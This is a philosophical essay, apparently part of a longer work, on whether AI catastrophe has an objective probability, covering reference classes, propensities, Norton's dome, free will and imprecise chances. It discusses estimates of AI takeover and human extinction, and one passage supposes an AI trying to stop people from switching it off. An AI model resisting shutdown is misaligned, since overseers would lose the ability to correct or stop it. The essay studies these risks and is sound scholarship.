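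This example is less worrying for a forecaster than it looks. The extra ball has such a weak effect that the share would not approach one half within a human lifetime, and the two rules give nearly the same probabilities for any number of draws a person could make. Page also warns that a long-run result may be too distant to be a useful prediction. Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually cover decades, so an error in the rules matters only if it noticeably changes the probabilities within that time.

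The rules may also change. Page suggests that historians' "lever points" may be moments when an outcome changes how later outcomes come about. AI might have several, such as a treaty that limits the most powerful systems, or the point when AI systems take over most AI research. Published forecasts could also change the rules by persuading governments to act.

Changing the rules does not necessarily remove the chance. Suppose that after four draws from Pólya's urn, all of them red, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the usual rule continues, and if it lands tails, each later draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Just before the toss, the chance that the share of red balls ends above 90% is half the 41% chance under the usual rule, or about 20%. This chance exists even though nobody could learn it from the first four draws, which contain no information about the coin.

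Some writing about path dependence blurs the difference between a chance that nobody can learn and one that does not exist. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* quotes the political scientist James Mahoney, who defines contingency as "the inability of theory to predict or explain, either deterministically or probabilistically", a specific outcome. This definition concerns what theories can do. If someone hid the rule for an urn, our theories might be unable to give probabilities for the draws, but each draw would still have a chance.

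A one-off event, such as the decay of a single atom, can have an objective chance, but Lewis does not assume that every event has one. On his account, an event's chance follows from the history so far together with truths about how chances depend on history. For the urn, those truths include the rule in the safe. For AI, they would have to cover matters like how likely governments are to sign a treaty, given everything that has happened up to now. There may be no such truths, in which case AI catastrophe has no objective chance, and no amount of evidence could reveal one. We cannot tell whether such truths exist from the fact that AI's development is path-dependent.

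In *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, Meacham (2005) lets chances depend on the laws and some background proposition, rather than requiring them to depend on the whole of history up to some time. The background proposition could be as limited as the temperature of a system at two moments. This proposal fits the probabilities physicists use for heat and gases better than Lewis's account does. But it also means one event can have different chances relative to different background facts, so anyone asking for the chance of AI catastrophe would have to specify which facts to include.

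## The reference-class problem

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from how often similar drivers, called the reference class, have had one. But every driver belongs to many possible reference classes. A 30-year-old taxi driver in Leeds could be grouped with other 30-year-olds, other taxi drivers or other people who drive in Leeds. Accidents may be common in one of these classes and rare in another, and nothing about the driver determines which class gives the right probability.

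The logician John Venn discussed the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In one of his examples, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An English person with tuberculosis can't tell from these figures whether to go. Such people may be a tiny part of both groups, so almost any proportion of them might benefit. Venn thought a probability was a proportion within a class, so on his view the patient's probability of benefiting is different in each class.

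Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who also identified probability with frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes contain fewer cases. Suppose that in a given year 5% of a city's 100,000 drivers have an accident, compared with 3 of the 20 (15%) who share your age and type of car. With only 20 drivers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 15% rate runs from about 3% to 38%. Two statisticians could reasonably disagree about whether to use the 5% or the 15%.

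If we keep narrowing the reference class, it eventually contains only the event itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises concluded that single events have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". If he was right, neither an AI catastrophe nor a particular person's death next year has a probability.

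The reference-class problem is serious when several sensible classes have very different frequencies. If every sensible class has the same frequency, the choice among them doesn't matter. On the roulette wheel described earlier, red comes up about half the time whether we count all spins or only those on Tuesdays. Silly classes don't matter either. Alan Hájek, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, belongs to a class of four whose other members are the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of them are under seven feet tall, but nobody would conclude that Hájek has a 50% chance of being under that height.

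### Six classes for AI

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for the effects of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at most kinds of thinking. Five of the classes give a probability of human extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
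| Newly dominant species | Other species that died out after one arrived | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
| Past inventions | Inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Present AI systems | Deaths in reported incidents, extrapolated to eight billion | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
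| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, medicines and meat | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |

The sixth class, governments and corporations, concerns only how much of the world's resources an AGI might control.

The same extinctions can give very different figures depending on how the reference class is described. About half of all species of megafauna, meaning large animals such as mammoths, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the reference class, the figure is 50%. If the class is great apes, the average is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%, because there are eight species and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11%.

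We could also divide the human record by place. By Freitas-Groff's figures, humans apparently killed off 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster might prefer the higher figures if they expect AI to overtake people suddenly, and the lower ones if they expect gradual progress.

For inventions, the recorded frequency of human extinction is zero, which obviously doesn't prove that the next invention is safe. Freitas-Groff therefore started from a standard statistical assumption called the Jeffreys prior. After n inventions without an extinction, it gives the next one a probability of

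P(extinction) = 1 / (2n + 2)

The lowest figure in the table, 0.6%, comes from counting 81 separate inventions. Grouping the same 81 inventions by similarity into nine categories raises the probability to 5%. The result also depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule of succession, another common choice, gives 1 / (n + 2), which is about 1.2% for 81 inventions and 9.1% for nine categories.

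The other classes are weaker. An AI system might try to kill people, unlike an asteroid, so the class of known threats could make the risk look too low. The highest figure for products is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and most recalled cars are not deadly. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the rest.

The estimated probability of human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Even with the weights fixed, the arithmetic mean is about 3.75% and the geometric mean about 0.03%, because very low estimates pull a geometric mean down sharply. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 0.1%.

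A common complaint about this method is that it turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps picking the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff agrees that a wide range of probabilities fits the record, but thinks the exercise still helps because it shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Only the megafauna class supports a probability of extinction around 50% or more, so people who estimate 80% have to rely heavily on that class or give reasons that do not come from a class. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, base their forecast on how training works, so the lack of other classes with such high frequencies does little to refute it.

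### Asteroids have a class and AI may not

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, deny that any of these comparisons can support a probability estimate. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that the problem is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015, belongs to classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction through AI is far more unusual than that. In their view, we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or past industrial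 revolutions about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Astronomers can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid impact even though, as with extinction from AI, there is no recorded case. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. The reference class of small impacts is useful because a theory connects it to the large impact that nobody has seen.

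Freitas-Groff's attempt to extrapolate from AI incidents shows how hard this is without such a theory. Few of the incidents had killed anyone, and none of the statistical curves fitted the data well enough to pass a test. Even a curve that fitted would help only if an AI takeover were a larger version of a self-driving car crash, as a large asteroid is of a small one. It probably isn't, because a takeover would involve an AI trying to stop people from switching it off, which a crashing car doesn't do.

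This is a strong argument against taking a number straight from one of the classes, but it does not show that the classes are useless. The record of megafauna extinctions is not evidence about whether anyone will build superhuman AI, but it is evidence about what can happen to less capable species once a more capable one exists. A forecaster could use it for that step and other evidence for the rest. The comparison is still loose, because people design AI systems and may be able to make them safe, whereas the megafauna had no such control over humans.

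A risk isn't small just because it lacks a reference class. Suppose we had reliable evidence that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years, but knew nothing else about them. We would have no earlier visits from which to calculate the danger, but it would be foolish to conclude that there was no danger. If AI catastrophe has no reference class, we can't use one to justify a probability of 0.01% any more than a probability of 10%.

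Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. But they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, so, like an estimate of 10%, it needs support from something other than a reference class.

### Every theory of probability has the problem

Philosophers have often treated the reference-class problem as a reason to reject the frequency theory. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that every informative theory of probability has some version of the problem.

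The classical theory defines an event's probability as the proportion of equally possible cases in which it happens, so the probability depends on how we divide up the cases, as in the example of the four micro-states. In the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence we use. Using all the relevant evidence may not solve this problem because, as Hájek (2023) observes in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, it is unclear how to tell which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

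You can have a credence without choosing a reference class. If you are 20% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, your credence is 20%. But coherence alone allows almost any credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is 99.9% confident that a particular sentence rules the universe, and who breaks no rule of probability. Subjectivists who want to exclude such beliefs often require credences to match known frequencies, and then they have to say which class the frequencies should come from.

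Hájek calls the theories of probability that escape the reference-class problem "no-theory theories", because they do not explain why a probability should guide what anyone believes or does. If he is right, a forecaster who presents P(doom) as just their own degree of belief avoids the problem, but gives other people no reason to rely on the estimate.

Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B from two unconditional probabilities:

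P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek (2003) doubts that this ratio is an adequate definition, because it is undefined if B has a probability of zero or no probability at all. Yet the probability that a coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is plainly 1/2, even if there is no such thing as the probability that Joe will toss it.

If conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability, we don't need to find the one true reference class. "The probability that this man will live to 80" is then an incomplete phrase, like "taller than". He has one probability of reaching 80 given that he is male and another given that he doesn't smoke, and the two are consistent.

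This suits AI well, because there could be a definite probability of catastrophe given a government's decision to allow a dangerous release, even if the decision itself has no probability. But as we saw earlier, that would not give us an overall probability of catastrophe.

Hájek admits that the remedy removes only the metaphysical question of which conditional probability is really *the* probability, and leaves the practical question of which one to act on. An insurer may accept that a customer has a hundred different conditional probabilities of dying this year, but it still has to charge a single premium. A government deciding whether to restrict AI likewise has to choose which probability to act on.

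### Propensities and the state of the whole world

Some philosophers hope to find a probability that belongs to a single event. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* distinguishes the general probability that an arbitrary roll of two fair dice comes up double six from the single-case probability that this roll, here and now, does. The general probability has an explicit reference class and doesn't change over time. The single-case probability is unconditional, so it seems not to need a reference class.

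A propensity is a tendency of a physical situation to produce a certain outcome, such as the tendency of glass to break. The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the modern theory in 1957, partly to make sense of probabilities for single events. WordDisk's *Karl Popper* describes a version in which a propensity belongs to the conditions that generate an outcome. If those exact conditions have a propensity of 0.3 to produce the outcome, it would occur in 30% of an endless series of repetitions.

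This raises the question of what to include in the conditions. We could describe a coin toss as a toss of this coin, a toss by this person, or a toss with this exact force in this exact breeze, and the last description might leave no doubt about the result. *Varieties of propensity* (Gillies, 2000) compares how different versions of the theory answer this question.

In Popper's later view and in David Miller's, a propensity depends on the whole situation. For Miller, this is the complete state of the universe at the time, or at least of the part that could affect the outcome. Since the world is in only one complete state at a time, nobody has to choose a reference class. If the laws of nature are indeterministic and assign a probability to AI catastrophe given that state, the catastrophe has one objective chance at that time.

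No one can measure the chance of AI catastrophe given the complete state of the world by counting outcomes, because that state never recurs. Gillies therefore regards such propensities as metaphysical rather than scientific. Moreover, if determinism is true, the chance is 0 or 1. List and Pivato's higher-level chances do not avoid the reference-class problem, because choosing a level of description is again a way of choosing a class.

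James Fetzer includes only the conditions that are causally or lawfully relevant. This is more practical, since the positions of distant stars presumably don't affect a coin toss. In principle it also picks out a single reference class, defined by all the relevant conditions. But nobody has a list of the conditions relevant to AI catastrophe, so a forecaster has to choose which ones to include, and leaving one out could change the probability. If history is as sensitive to small causes as some historians think, the full list might include nearly everything, which would bring Fetzer's theory close to Miller's.

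Gillies prefers a long-run theory, in which propensities belong to repeatable conditions and show up as frequencies over many repetitions, so experimenters can test claims about them. But a single event falls under many sets of repeatable conditions. Someone who dies at 45 may also be a smoker and a cyclist, and each description has its own long-run frequency of death. Gillies concludes that many single events have no fully objective probability, though games of chance may be exceptions.

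Identifying propensities with probabilities raises a further difficulty. If a release has a probability of producing a catastrophe, the rules of probability also let us calculate the probability of the release given the catastrophe. But this second probability can't be a propensity, because a catastrophe has no tendency to produce a release that happened before it. Philosophers call this Humphreys' paradox, and *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that a variant of it threatens Gillies's account. Gillies denies that the paradox forces us to abandon the usual rules of probability. The dispute matters little for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because they run from causes to effects.

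Propensity theories therefore do not give forecasters a usable solution to the reference-class problem. Miller assigns each event a unique chance that cannot be measured. Gillies's chances are measurable, but they belong to kinds of events rather than to single events.

### "Doom" is not one event

So far we have assumed that everyone is talking about the same catastrophe. The forum post *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)" for most* complains that people use "P(doom)" to mean many different things. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills everyone. Other people also count nuclear war and climate change. One commenter recalls that the philosopher Toby Ord popularised estimates for the period up to 2100, and another thinks most current discussions concern the next ten years or less.

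The deadline alone can explain a large disagreement. If the risk were a constant 0.5% a year from the start of 2027, the probability of catastrophe would be about 2% by the end of 2030 and about 31% by the end of 2100. Someone who thinks today's language models won't lead to AGI, but that AGI will be hard to control when it arrives, might give an even lower figure for 2030 and a higher one for 2100.

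P(doom) also depends on which outcomes count as doom. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 3% chance, a permanent loss of human control without extinction 9%, and a lasting collapse of civilisation without either 8%. The forecaster's P(doom) is 3% if only extinction counts, 12% if loss of control counts too, and 20% if all three count.

Freitas-Groff found that estimates for extinction ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, while those for AGI controlling resources that people now control ran from 5% to 60%. Many technologies have transformed society and none has ended humanity, so the historical record makes AI gaining great power look much more likely than extinction. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to fall somewhere between the two. AI control of resources would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since AI might use them in ways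 that benefit people.

A forecast also needs an assumption about how people will respond. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. It is much harder to imagine AI development without any attempt at safety, because companies try to make their systems do what customers want in order to sell them. A probability of catastrophe "if we do nothing" is therefore badly defined unless the forecaster says which of these efforts would stop.

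Forecasters can remove this ambiguity by defining the event, for example as "human extinction caused by AI before 2100, if governments adopt no new restrictions". The definition may change which reference classes are sensible. The fate of the megafauna is an obvious comparison for extinction, while the growth of governments and corporations may be a better one for a loss of control. But the defined event still belongs to many classes, so the reference-class problem remains.

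### Objective relative to a class

A probability can depend on a reference class and still be objective once someone states the class. Anyone who counts the same megafauna in the same way will get the same proportion. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are objective.

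But this is an objective fact about megafauna, and we need a reference class that includes AI catastrophe. The obvious choice is the set of occasions on which a society like ours builds superhuman AI. We have no record of any such occasion, so we can't look up a frequency. There might still be a propensity, but only if the conditions were detailed enough to determine one. "Someone builds superhuman AI" covers both careful and reckless projects, and the probability of catastrophe across all of them depends on how much weight each kind gets. A forecaster can instead ask for the probability given one kind of project, but even that might not have an objective value.

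The reference-class problem has little to do with historical contingency. Doctors meet it whenever they apply the results of a medical trial to a patient, who may differ from the people in the trial in age, weight or other illnesses. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) criticises a proposal to solve the problem in medicine by treating each patient's probability as a credence. The problem arises whether or not the patient's recovery would be a turning point in history. Conversely, the colour a roulette wheel lands on is extremely sensitive to small causes, but the choice of reference class hardly affects its probability.

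However, contingency can make the problem worse. Wong's measure of contingency already depends on a choice of modal range. If an outcome depends heavily on an earlier event, its frequency will also differ sharply between the cases where that event happened and the cases where it didn't. Suppose 2% of races to build superhuman AI end in catastrophe when the leading company is cautious, and 40% do when it is reckless. The frequency of catastrophe is then 21% in a class where half the leaders are cautious and 5.8% in a class where nine in ten are. If caution made no difference, the share of cautious leaders would not affect the frequency.

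## Unpredictability to which no probability attaches

Some critics of P(doom) seem to think that several outcomes are possible and nothing in the world gives any of them a probability. This is a stronger claim than saying that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be discovered, or that it differs between reference classes. If no probability attached to which way a decision about AI would go, and a catastrophe depended heavily on that decision, the overall probability of catastrophe would be largely undetermined.

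People often cite the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in support of this view, but both were making a different point. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone deciding whether to start an unusual business has no similar cases to count. Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a particular copper price in twenty years. "We simply do not know", he concluded. He thought of probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis, and held that some of these relations have no numerical value.

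Both were writing about what people can know. If 30 of the 100 balls in a well-shaken urn are red, the chance of drawing a red one is 30% even if you don't know how many are red, and you could find this out by counting. The stronger claim is that some events would have no probability even for someone who knew the complete state of the world and all its laws.

### A mass on a dome

The clearest example comes from Newton's physics. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, imagines a point mass, an object with mass but no size, at rest on top of a frictionless dome. Let r be the distance from the top, measured along the surface. Norton chose the dome's shape so that gravity pushes a unit mass outwards with a force of √r. By Newton's second law, its acceleration is then

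r″ = √r

At the top, r is zero and so is the force, so the mass can stay there forever. But the equation also has other solutions. The mass can stay at rest until any time T and then slide off in any direction, with its distance from the top at a later time t given by

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

The acceleration in this case is (t − T)² / 12, which equals √r, so the mass obeys Newton's law throughout. Nothing nudges it at time T, when its acceleration is still zero, and there is no first moment of acceleration at which a cause could act. According to Norton, the best explanation we can give is that the mass moved "because it could".

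Newton's laws allow every value of T but assign no probability to any of them. Emery's silver atoms are also unpredictable, but the laws of Sally's world give each atom a definite chance of going up.

We could try to add the missing probabilities ourselves. Norton (2016), in *Indeterministic Physical Systems*, begins with the formula for radioactive decay, which seems suitable because neither an atom nor the mass is affected by how long it has already waited. The probability that the mass has moved by time t would be

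P(moved by t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how long the wait tends to be. If τ is one millisecond, the mass has a 99.9% chance of moving within seven milliseconds. If τ is a thousand years, it has only a 0.1% chance of moving within the first year. Physicists can measure τ for a radioactive element, but nothing about the dome determines its value.

Giving every second the same probability doesn't work either. There are infinitely many seconds, so if each has the same positive probability, the total is infinite. Some mathematicians would allow each second to have probability zero while all of time has probability one. The mass would then be certain to wait longer than a second. But if we spread the probability evenly over 1/T instead of over the waiting time T, the mass is certain to move within the first second. Norton concludes that any choice of probabilities adds a fact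 that the physics doesn't contain.

Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2021), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, do assign probabilities to the dome. They let the mass start infinitely close to the top, with an infinitely small velocity, and assume a uniform distribution over these starting conditions. The mass then slides off immediately with probability 1, and if it can go only left or right, each direction has a probability of 1/2. Their distribution is reasonable, because physicists usually use it for positions and momenta, but it is an addition to Newton's laws, much like the weights for the four micro-states. They acknowledge that a different way of placing the mass could justify different probabilities.

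### Could a real object do this?

Many physicists dismiss the dome as "unphysical". Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, strengthen this objection by replacing the point mass with a rigid sphere. They prove that a sphere, however small, stays at the top forever if it starts there exactly at rest. When the sphere moves slightly, its centre follows a gentler curve than the surface, as if the sphere were tipping over a point. A point mass can travel from the top to a distance r in time 2√3 × r^(1/4), in the units used above, whereas the corresponding time for the sphere is infinite. Chen and Kuo extend the result to many other bodies, including some that can change shape.

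Norton accepts that nobody could build the dome, since quantum mechanics does not allow an object to be exactly at rest in an exact position. But the example is about what Newton's theory implies, and textbooks on that theory are full of point masses and frictionless surfaces. Norton also doubts that physicists could rescue determinism by adding a fourth law. A law that only required determinism would leave open which of the possible motions the mass should follow.

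This is a good defence of the claim that Newton's theory is not deterministic. It also shows that laws of nature could allow several outcomes without giving them probabilities. But it provides no evidence that any real event is like this, let alone a decision by an AI company. Norton adds that the same kind of indeterminism is common in systems with infinitely many parts. Unlike a finite row of any length, an infinite row of ever-smaller dominoes could fall over spontaneously, with each domino knocked down by the next smaller one and no first domino to fall.

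### Replaying a decision

Human choices seem a more likely place to find events without probabilities. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 2000 that an undetermined choice would have a probability. Buchak rejects this argument in *Free Acts and Chance*.

Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, and the past and the laws of nature don't determine what she will do. God repeatedly resets the universe to the moment before her decision and lets it run again. Alice might lie in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, with the proportion of lies settling at about 30%. Van Inwagen thought that the proportion would almost certainly settle in this way, and that Alice must therefore have had a 30% chance of lying in the original case. He went on to argue that her decision was a mere matter of chance, and so not free.

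Van Inwagen relied on the law of large numbers, according to which, if every trial has the same probability of success, the proportion of successes will very probably approach that probability as the number of trials grows. But the law applies only if there is a probability, which is what van Inwagen wanted to prove. Buchak argues that if there isn't one, Alice could lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever, and nothing in the story makes this unlikely.

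Buchak's reply shows that imagining replays can't establish that free choices have probabilities, but it doesn't prove that they lack them. Buchak also thinks physics doesn't clearly settle the matter. Hájek has argued that quantum mechanics gives the probability of each result if a scientist makes a measurement, but not the probability that the scientist will make it.

Schlosser defends the replay thought experiment against Buchak in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*. In *Rolling back the Rollback Argument*, Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) think that we should attribute objective probabilities to choices only if doing so helps to explain something, and that such probabilities conflict with one kind of control over our actions. But many philosophers think a choice can be free even if it has a definite chance, or even if earlier events determine it. If they are right, the freedom of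 the people developing AI is no reason to think that their decisions lack probabilities.

### Aaronson's "freebits"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a physical source for such choices in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He proposed that the universe might contain "freebits", tiny quantum systems left over from its earliest moments, whose states have no correct probability distribution. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough, because quantum mechanics gives a probability for each result once we know the state of a system. Quantum mechanics also forbids copying an unknown state, so nobody could study a freebit by making copies of it. If processes in the brain amplified the effects of freebits, some human decisions might have no probability, even for someone who knew everything that could be measured beforehand.

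Aaronson called this "Knightian" uncertainty, although Knight was writing about business and never claimed that physics leaves some events without probabilities. He offered the idea as a speculation worth exploring and discussed several objections to it. Freebits may not exist if a law fixes the initial state of the universe, as some physicists and philosophers have proposed. The weather also amplifies tiny disturbances, yet meteorologists can give good probabilities for rain. A Bayesian can object that anyone forced to bet on a freebit must choose some odds, but this shows only that people can have credences about it.

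The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in the brain break down far too quickly to play a part in thought. His calculation does not refute Aaronson's idea, which requires only that small quantum effects be amplified. But nobody has found a freebit or shown that a decision depended on one.

### Frequencies that never settle

Buchak's example shows that a proportion can keep changing no matter how many cases we count. A simpler sequence shows why more clearly. It starts with a single 1, followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. The table shows the share of 1s at the end of each block.

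| Digits so far | Number of 1s | Share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 71.4% |
| 15 | 5 | 33.3% |
| 31 | 21 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 21 | 33.3% |
| 127 | 85 | 66.9% |

Each block is longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the share of 1s never settles and keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Von Mises defined probability as the value at which a frequency settles, so by his definition the probability of a 1 in this sequence is undefined.

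A sequence like this can still be perfectly predictable, since anyone who knows the rule can work out the billionth digit. A frequency that never settles also doesn't show that the individual events have no chances. Suppose we replace each 1 with a toss of a coin with a 90% chance of heads, and each 0 with a toss of a coin with a 10% chance. The share of heads will almost certainly keep swinging between about 37% and 63%, even though every toss has a definite chance of heads.

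In *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) extend von Mises's definition to sequences whose frequencies never settle. Instead of one probability, they use the lowest and highest values that the frequency keeps approaching. In the sequence of blocks, the lower probability of a 1 is 1/3 and the upper probability is 2/3. If a frequency does settle, the two are equal and give an ordinary probability. They also prove that, when there are finitely many outcomes, every consistent set of such bounds fits some sequence.

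Researchers disagree about how often real frequencies fail to settle. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) calls the claim that frequencies settle a "well-corroborated scientific hypothesis", but Fröhlich and colleagues cite measurements in which frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods. The extended version of their paper, *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023), begins with a remark by Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky that random behaviour breaks down once we study people's deliberate actions. That may be too sweeping, since Pierre-Simon Laplace noted that the number of undeliverable letters at the Paris post office was about the same every year, although each resulted from somebody's own mistake.

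No finite amount of data can settle the question. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* describes a coin that lands heads half the time for an unimaginably long period, and a quarter of the time forever after. Someone who watched only the first period would see no sign of the change.

### Upper and lower chances

The bounds that Fröhlich and colleagues define belong to a whole sequence, so they do not apply to an event that happens only once. Walley and Fine's *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability* (1982) developed a theory that can apply to a single trial. They thought an objective probability could be an interval, and that intervals could represent a kind of indeterminacy that ordinary probabilities do not capture.

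For example, suppose that the chance of governments signing a treaty on AI is the interval from 20% to 70%. The chance that they don't sign is then the interval from 30% to 80%. The two lower probabilities add up to only 50%, even though governments are certain either to sign or not to sign. In general, if A and B can't both happen, lower probabilities satisfy

lower P(A or B) ≥ lower P(A) + lower P(B)

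whereas ordinary probabilities would make the two sides equal. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) gives this rule and describes how Walley and Fine would estimate a lower probability. They repeat the trial many times, ignore the early results, and take the lowest value that the running frequency reaches afterwards. If we ignore the first seven digits of the sequence of blocks and stop after 63, this gives 1/3.

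On Walley and Fine's theory, there may be no figure more exact than the interval for the treaty. This makes the interval different from a margin of error. A pollster who estimates support for a treaty at between 20% and 70% assumes that the true figure lies in that range, and could find it by asking more people.

Cattaneo (2017), in *Empirical Interpretation of Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that an interval has a clear empirical meaning only if we could estimate it from a finite amount of data, and finds that this is possible only in very limited settings. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, study what it would mean for data to come from a set of probability distributions instead of one. All this work relies on repeated observations, which we don't have for the most important decisions about AI.

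Glynn, who now publishes as Luke Fenton-Glynn, arrives at interval chances in another way in *Imprecise Chance and the Best System Analysis* (2019). Fenton-Glynn argues that there is no uniquely correct way to balance Lewis's criteria of simplicity, informativeness and fit, so several systems of laws and chances may be equally good. If some of them give an event a chance of 20% and others give it 30%, its chance is imprecise.

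This does not require free will or unusual physics, so it is a more plausible source of imprecise chances than the dome or freebits. One could reply that we just haven't decided exactly what "chance" means, and that nothing in the world is imprecise. Either way, no single number would be the chance of the event.

### Decisions about AI

This kind of contingency would leave AI catastrophe without a probability only if at least one decision leading to it were not determined by everything that had happened before. The decision could be undetermined at the level of physics or, if List and Pivato are right, at a higher level. The laws at that level would also have to leave the possible choices without probabilities. Random events in a leader's brain would not be enough, because quantum mechanics normally gives such events probabilities.

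The decision would also have to make a large difference to the outcome. If catastrophe is about equally probable whichever way the decision goes, it hardly matters that the decision itself has no objective probability.

We can estimate the probability of catastrophe more narrowly if the events it depends on have imprecise probabilities than if they have none. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 1% if governments sign the treaty and 30% if they don't. If the probability that they sign is imprecise, ranging from 20% to 70%, the probability of catastrophe ranges from 9.7% to 24.2%. If no probability attached to their signing, we could say only that the probability of catastrophe was between 1% and 30%.

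A decision with no definite chance overall can still have one given some earlier event. But Buchak points out that if the earlier event has a definite chance, the decision can't have definite chances both given the event and given its absence, because we could then average them to get the decision's overall chance. Suppose a committee member's vote on slowing down AI has no definite chance, and a whistleblower has a 40% chance of coming forward the day before. Then the vote must lack a definite chance either if the whistleblower comes forward, or if they don't, or both. Events that lead up to a decision can therefore have definite chances, but we can't combine them into a chance for the decision.

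If AI catastrophe has no probability, the reason probably lies in what people do or in the model's surroundings rather than in the AI systems themselves. As Aaronson noted, people can copy a computer program and run it again from the same state. A language model typically calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities. For a given model and input, these calculations also determine the probability of each possible response.

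It is hard to see what evidence could show that no probability attached to a decision. We can't replay the decision, and even a million replays wouldn't be conclusive. If the proportion of replays with a given outcome kept swinging, there might still be a definite chance that was changing. If the proportion settled, most people would believe there was a definite chance, but it could be a coincidence. Norton discusses a hundred domes on which every mass starts to move after exactly 16.8 seconds. Someone who was sure that Newton's laws were complete would have to call this a coincidence and could not predict what the next mass would do, but in practice almost anyone would look for another law.

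Good calibration wouldn't settle whether political decisions have objective chances either. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can eventually become well calibrated on any sequence of events, without knowing anything about what produces it.

The best evidence that human decisions can lack objective probabilities would be a successful theory that listed the possible choices without assigning them probabilities, as Newton's laws do for the possible motions of a ball on Norton's dome. No such theory exists. But we also have no theory that assigns every human decision an objective chance, so someone who claims that AI catastrophe has an exact objective probability is making an assumption too.

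## What estimates of AI catastrophe can still mean

Nobody has shown that AI catastrophe has an objective probability, but people still give estimates such as 10%. Such an estimate could be a degree of belief, an average over several possible chances, a forecast that applies only under some condition, or a rough summary of a range.

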